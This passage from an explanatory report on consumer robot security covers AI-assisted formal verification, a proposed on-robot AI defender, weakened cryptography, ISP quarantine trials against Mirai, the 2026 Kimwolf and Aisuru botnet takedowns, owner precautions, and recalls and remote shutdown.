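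AI can also help prove that software is free of a certain kind of mistake. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the property held. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model. This work used to be very slow; the proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

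For robots, the most useful of these proofs concern memory errors. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with such an error on any input up to a set size. A similar proof for the G1's Bluetooth software could have ruled out the buffer overflow that Laflamme used. It would not have ruled out the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud, because software without that check can be free of memory errors. Somebody would also have to specify that only the owner may obtain the key and prove that the cloud software enforces this.

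The most ambitious proposal is to put an AI defender on the robot itself. In a March paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest an agent that learns the robot's normal behaviour, detects unusual connections, and repairs some flaws by itself, for example by replacing a shared password or closing a debug service. Agents on different robots would also send each other warnings. The paper includes no test of this system. Alias Robotics later reported that its defence product blocked most attacks on two robots, but blocking an attack is easier than safely changing a robot's settings while someone is using it.

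False alarms would be a problem in a large fleet. If the defender raised one per robot every 1,000 days, 1.5 million robots would produce 1,500 a day. A false alarm that stops a vacuum is a nuisance, but one that switches off an exoskeleton while its wearer is on a staircase could injure them. A defender on the robot would also struggle to catch attacks that use a flaw like the Romo's, because a stranger's command arrives from the genuine broker and looks like the owner's.

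Much of what the proposed agent would repair does not require AI. Hookii could have closed its debug service before selling the mower.

### Ageing cryptography

Modern Robotics reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said AI companies had told it of discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

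A robot uses this kind of cryptography to check that it is talking to the maker's server and that an update carries the maker's signature. If an attacker could break the signature algorithm, they could forge an update that every robot of that model would accept, even if the maker used separate keys and narrow permissions.

A maker can prepare by sending an update that adds one of the newer signature algorithms, but it must do this while the old signature is still trustworthy, because the robot will use the old one to check the update. Some chips store the key for the first stage of start-up in memory that nobody can rewrite, so those robots may need new hardware for a full repair. The newer signatures are also larger, which could be awkward for the smallest chips.

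Robots that no longer get updates will keep using the old algorithms. This could include foreign-made vacuums in the United States if the FCC lets its waiver for updates expire in 2029. Makers of robots without updates would have to either accept connections they can no longer trust or cut the robots off. If cut off, a vacuum that works without the cloud could still clean, but a companion robot that gets its replies from a server would no longer be able to talk.

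Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can yet say which robots the discoveries affect. For many of the robots that researchers have examined, missing checks are a much more pressing problem than broken algorithms. The HOBOT window cleaner, for example, accepted firmware data with no signature, so an attacker would not need to break an algorithm.

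## What network operators, police and owners can do

When a maker does not repair its robots, network operators, police and owners can still limit the damage. The best-tested measure is for internet providers to cut customers with infected devices off from most of the internet until they deal with the problem. Police have taken over the servers behind several large botnets, but new botnets soon appeared. Owners can block some ways into a robot, but they cannot repair a flaw in the maker's cloud.

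### Quarantine by the internet provider

A device infected with Mirai scans the internet for more victims, and organisations that monitor such scans report the source addresses to internet providers. Only the provider knows which customer is using an address. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that 87% of Mirai-infected addresses were in consumer broadband networks, so providers are well placed to act.

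A European provider that worked with researchers puts infected customers in a "walled garden", a quarantine that blocks almost the whole internet. Customers who open a browser see a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They can reach only 41 approved domains, for services such as webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Most can release themselves by filling in a form about what they did to remove the infection. The provider withdraws this option from customers it quarantines repeatedly, and releases anyone still quarantined after 30 days.

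Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to no notice for 14 days. They also followed 97 customers whom the provider had earlier quarantined with an older message, and customers of two related networks that sent no notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
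| Trial: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Trial: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Trial: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine, older message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The researchers treated a customer's connection as never having been clean if it showed signs of infection in the three weeks after the trial period.

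Quarantine did better than sending no notice by 18 percentage points. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points to more than 30. Email had no detectable effect, and of the customers the researchers interviewed who were sent an email, only half remembered receiving it.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, or nearly three callers for every extra connection cleaned. Some customers who ran small businesses from home said they had lost money. Noroozian writes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantining "works but is costly". The provider pays for the calls and risks losing annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to the websites that the botnet would have attacked.

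*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a second trial, held in the Netherlands in 2019. The researchers randomly assigned 177 infected customers to the same three kinds of treatment, but a mail server fault left only 16 in the email group. They then surveyed 95 of the customers by phone. Of the 50 who had received a notice of either kind, 43 (86%) had clean connections, compared with 23 (51%) of the 45 who had not.

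This gap is nearly twice as large as the one in the first trial, but it is based only on customers who answered the phone. They made up 66% of the quarantined customers and 44% of those without a notice, and they may differ from customers who didn't answer.

The notice gave five instructions: find the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router, and change its password. The instructions had to be general because a provider usually cannot tell which device is infected. Only 24% of notified customers followed all five, although 92% followed at least one. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that following all five raised the probability of a clean connection by 32%, and that competing malware in the same home lowered it by 54%.

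Providers could treat robots recruited into a botnet the same way, because an infected robot scanning for victims would show up in the same data. They probably wouldn't notice a stranger watching through a vacuum's camera, since that traffic looks like the owner's. Providers would need to add the robot makers' update servers to their approved domains, or the quarantine would block the firmware that could fix the robot.

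### Why restarting a device was not enough

Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it but left the factory password in place. In a laboratory, Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. None showed signs of active infection after the restart, but six were soon reinfected. The router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average, and the slowest of the six, a storage drive, took 47 minutes.

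The seventh device, a camera, remained uninfected for 48 hours. It refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password, which stopped malware that guessed passwords quickly and then moved on to other devices.

Real customers did much better than these tests would predict. Of the 97 whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of infection again in the next five months. Around 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, which would partly explain the low number. Resetting a router can also close the path through which Mirai reached a camera.

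Neither explains why infections also disappeared for most customers who received no notice, and stayed away for weeks. Some of their devices may have been in use only briefly, since about 37% of infections in that group appeared once or twice in the data and vanished within an hour. The researchers looked for other explanations but call the result a mystery.

Customers could get rid of the infection without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their PC, which could not have removed malware from a camera. They took longer than the others, but 90% of them had clean devices within two weeks.

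The results may not carry over to newer malware. Rodríguez (2022) describes malware that survives a restart and that owners have no good tools to remove. An intruder with root access to a robot can often make lasting changes too, so a restart might not remove them. Changing the password doesn't always help either. During the 2019 trial, one version of Mirai was bypassing the login by exploiting a flaw in home-automation software.

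### Arrests and seized servers

The Mirai prosecutions gained the FBI three useful helpers but came too late to stop Mirai, because its authors had already published the code.

In March 2026 the authorities targeted the command servers first. An infected device must contact a command server for instructions, and it usually finds the server through a domain name. If police take over the domain name or the server, the device stops receiving instructions but stays infected.

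On 19 March, American investigators seized US-registered domains, virtual servers and other equipment that controlled the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. An investigative service of the US Department of Defense led the case because the botnets had attacked the department's addresses. According to the US Department of Justice, police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators at the same time.

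Ontario police searched Jacob Butler's Ottawa home that day and took several devices. American prosecutors charged him on 10 April with offences related to developing and running Kimwolf, according to Alaska Native News (2026), but kept the complaint sealed until Canadian police arrested him on 20 May. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that he faces one American count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and three Canadian charges. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. People familiar with the investigation told KrebsOnSecurity that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

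Prosecutors charged a suspect, Butler, within about six months of Kimwolf's appearance in October 2025, much faster than in the Mirai case. The complaint suggests that ordinary records made this possible. Investigators connected Butler to the botnet through internet addresses, account details, payments and messages, and he had apparently done little to separate his real name from his online one.

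### How soon the attacks returned

Other botnets were ready to take over. FastNetMon, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, described a new one in *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) on 20 March, the day after the operation. Aisuru itself had quickly expanded to fill the gap after authorities disrupted an earlier botnet, RapperBot, in August 2025, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. Seizing a server doesn't fix the weakness in the cameras and TV boxes, so any rival who knows it can infect them.

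April 2026 was the busiest month of the half-year for DDoS attacks on the networks that Cloudflare protects. Attack traffic fell afterwards, which Cloudflare tentatively links to another police action, Operation PowerOFF. The operation involved 21 countries and targeted services that sell attacks, along with more than 75,000 of their customers. It took down 53 domains and led to four arrests.

The number of very large attacks doesn't clearly show whether the March operation worked. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) reports 219 attacks above 1 Tbps in the last quarter of 2025. The number fell in the next quarter, before the operation could have had much effect, and the sixfold rise came after the operation.

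That rise does not prove that the four botnets recovered, since attackers were also using other people's servers more. But that does not fully explain the rise, because the largest growing category was floods aimed at domain name servers, and Cloudflare describes those floods as sent by a botnet.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version of the Kimwolf botnet that disguises its attacks as ordinary web browsing. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that this version has been active since February, so it was already running when police seized the older versions' servers.

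The new version finds its command server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, which is stored on thousands of computers around the world. No company controls the entry, so a court cannot order one to remove it. If that lookup fails, the malware tries an address on the anonymous Tor network. Police could still seize the server if they found it, but the servers that Unit 42 traced appear to be in Russia. It is unclear whether Kimwolf's original operators made this version or somebody else used the name.

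Criminals had been preparing for a seizure for some time. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Category Archives*, Kimwolf disrupted the anonymity network I2P in February, around the time Kimwolf's operators began using it to protect their servers.

Seizing servers is still worthwhile, because it reduces attacks for a few weeks, which spares some victims, and the servers can contain evidence. But the effect is too brief for seizures to replace repairs to the devices.

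### What Synthient and the cloud companies contributed

On 2 January 2026 Synthient published the weakness in proxy services that let Kimwolf get behind home routers. The disclosure targeted how the botnet spread rather than its servers. In March KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the disclosure had slowed Kimwolf "somewhat", but in May it said researchers had slowed the spread dramatically. The fall in very large attacks in the first quarter fits either description, though it could have other causes.

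Publishing the method did not stop other criminals from using it. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division found that the JackSkid botnet also used residential proxies. JackSkid's operators may have learned the method from Synthient's publication or from Kimwolf itself, since attackers had been exploiting the weakness for months.

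The work made Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, a target. Somebody using Butler's alleged nickname claimed responsibility for at least two "swatting" attacks on him, in which a false emergency call sends armed police to the victim's home. Researchers with less support might reasonably decide not to publish their findings.

Large network companies can act without waiting for a court order. Over four months, Lumen, which carries internet traffic for other companies, discarded traffic to more than 550 command servers belonging to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. Messages from infected devices could no longer reach those servers through Lumen's network. The number is high because the botnets' operators kept setting up new servers, which limits what this approach can achieve.

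Cloud companies also see attacks that no single victim could reconstruct. Cloudflare gives providers a free list of the addresses in their networks that take part in attacks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. A provider could use that list to decide whom to quarantine. The Department of Justice thanked Cloudflare, Amazon, Google, Akamai and more than a dozen other organisations for their help in March, but did not say what each had done.

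On 2 November, Google announced that it and other companies had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The boxes came with malicious software already installed, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives*, so buyers could not have prevented the infection. People involved expected the action to cut the botnet off from another 10 million devices.

The most useful intervention might come from the company that hosts a robot maker's message broker, as Amazon does for Shark vacuums. If a maker ignored a serious flaw, its host could threaten to suspend the service, much as hosts already do with customers who send spam. But suspension would cut off every owner, and a host cannot easily judge whether a maker's permission rules are wrong.

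### What owners can do

The table shows what an owner's precautions do about each of the three routes to a robot.

| Precaution | Nearby radio | Home network | Maker's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate home network | No effect | Blocks attackers on the main network | No effect |
| Firmware updates | Close flaws the maker has fixed | Close flaws the maker has fixed | Close flaws in the robot, not on the server |
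| Strong, unique passwords | Usually no effect | Keep strangers off the Wi-Fi | Block logins with leaked passwords |
| Camera cover | Hides the picture only | Hides the picture only | Hides the picture only |
| Taking the robot offline | May leave Bluetooth open | Blocks it | Blocks control, but leaves stored data |

None of these precautions fixes a flaw in the maker's cloud. A Romo owner with a long password, the latest firmware and a separate network for the robot would still have been exposed to Azdoufal's program.

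A separate network is most useful against malware like Kimwolf, which uses one device in the home to attack others. Many routers offer a guest network that can serve this purpose. A separate network also protects the owner's computers from a hijacked robot, which is why Matt Petach isolated his Yarbo mower. But some guest networks let the devices on them contact each other, so putting a robot and a cheap TV box on the same one might achieve nothing. Owners can look for a setting that isolates devices, but an app that controls the robot over the home Wi-Fi may then stop working.

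Updates are the only precaution in the table that removes a flaw, and they work only if the maker has written a fix. Automatic updates are the sensible choice for most people. Yarbo's old updates restored a shared password, but one maker's bad updates are not a good reason to avoid updates in general.

A unique account password protects against credential stuffing, which Ecovacs blamed for the 2024 hijackings. It would not have helped against the Shark flaw, where an attacker needed no account. The Wi-Fi password also helps, but mainly against people within range of the network.

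Opaque tape over a camera blocks its view even if an intruder has root access. The intruder can still use the microphone and see the floor plan, and a robot that navigates by camera may not work with the tape on. Owners of laser-guided vacuums lose little by covering a camera they never use. Other owners can reduce what an intruder sees by keeping the robot out of bedrooms and docking it facing a wall.

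Taking a robot offline gives the strongest protection short of switching it off, but it also stops updates. Changing the Wi-Fi password may not be enough to disconnect a mower that has its own mobile-data connection. Data the maker has already stored also stays on its servers. An Eiliko owner who unplugged the robot would still have had old conversations in Energize Lab's database, so it also makes sense to ask the maker to delete the account and its data.

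This advice is based mostly on how robots connect, not on trials. The provider studies give it some indirect support, because disconnecting a device was one of the most common steps that quarantined customers took. But the quarantine gave those customers a reason to act, and few people will rearrange their home network because of a vacuum that seems to be working normally.

### Recalls and remote shutdown

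Sometimes a robot is too dangerous to leave in use while the maker prepares a fix. A likely example is a mower that strangers can steer and whose emergency stop they may be able to cancel. A recall removes such machines from homes and gardens or replaces the faulty part. It is the right response when software cannot solve the problem, for instance when an emergency stop needs new wiring.

Recalls are slow, and they only work if owners hear about them and respond. Even a regulator's order doesn't help someone who bought a robot directly from a small company abroad that has since closed.

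Remote shutdown is much faster. In the mildest form, the maker switches off the risky feature on its servers, as Yarbo did in May 2026 when it temporarily disabled its remote-access connections. SharkNinja could have considered something similar while it corrected its permission rule. Its customers would have temporarily lost remote control, but their vacuums could presumably have kept cleaning.

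A maker could also build in a command that stops the motors of every robot in the fleet. This is riskier, because an attacker who reached the message broker could send the same command. Someone with access like Azdoufal's could disable thousands of robots at once, perhaps for ransom. Stopping a mower's blades is harmless at almost any moment, but a window cleaner could fall onto the street if its suction were switched off.

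Makers can reduce this danger by designing the robot to accept a shutdown order only if it is signed with a key that the broker does not hold, so that breaking into the broker is not enough to issue a valid order. Two employees should have to approve each order. The robot should move into a safe position before it stops, and the owner should be able to reverse the shutdown by pressing a physical button. Even then, an intruder who already had root access to a robot could make it ignore the order.

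A fleet-wide off switch is not worth the risk for most vacuums, because refusing connections at the server blocks remote attackers without giving them anything new to abuse. The switch is easier to justify for mowers and other machines that can injure people, provided it can only stop the dangerous part, not restart it.

### Evidence for each measure

| Measure | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
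| Provider quarantine | Randomised trial: 92% clean after 14 days, against 74% without notice | Costly; misses intruders who use the maker's cloud |
| Provider email | No detectable effect in the one trial large enough to test it | Customers overlook it |
| Restarting the device | Stopped Mirai on all seven laboratory devices; six soon caught it again | Leaves the flaw, and newer malware survives it |
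| Prosecution | Mirai's authors stopped and helped the FBI | Others can keep using published code |
| Seizing command servers | Disrupted four botnets in March 2026 | New botnets and a sturdier Kimwolf; devices remain vulnerable |
| Publishing how a botnet spreads | Slowed Kimwolf, by an uncertain amount | Other botnets used the same method |
| Blocking by network companies | More than 550 command servers blocked in four months | Operators set up new servers |
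| Separate home network | Follows from how the devices connect; no trial | Bluetooth and the maker's cloud |
| Updates | Remove the flaws that makers have fixed | Need a maker that writes fixes |
| Strong passwords | Prevent logins with guessed or leaked passwords | Useless where the server doesn't check permissions |
| Camera cover | Works whatever the software does | Sound, maps and movement |
| Disconnection | Common among customers whose infections ended | No updates; data already stored; sometimes Bluetooth |
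| Recall | Little evidence for consumer robots | Slow, and some owners never respond |
| Remote shutdown | Yarbo disabled its remote-access connections | Attackers could misuse a fleet-wide command |
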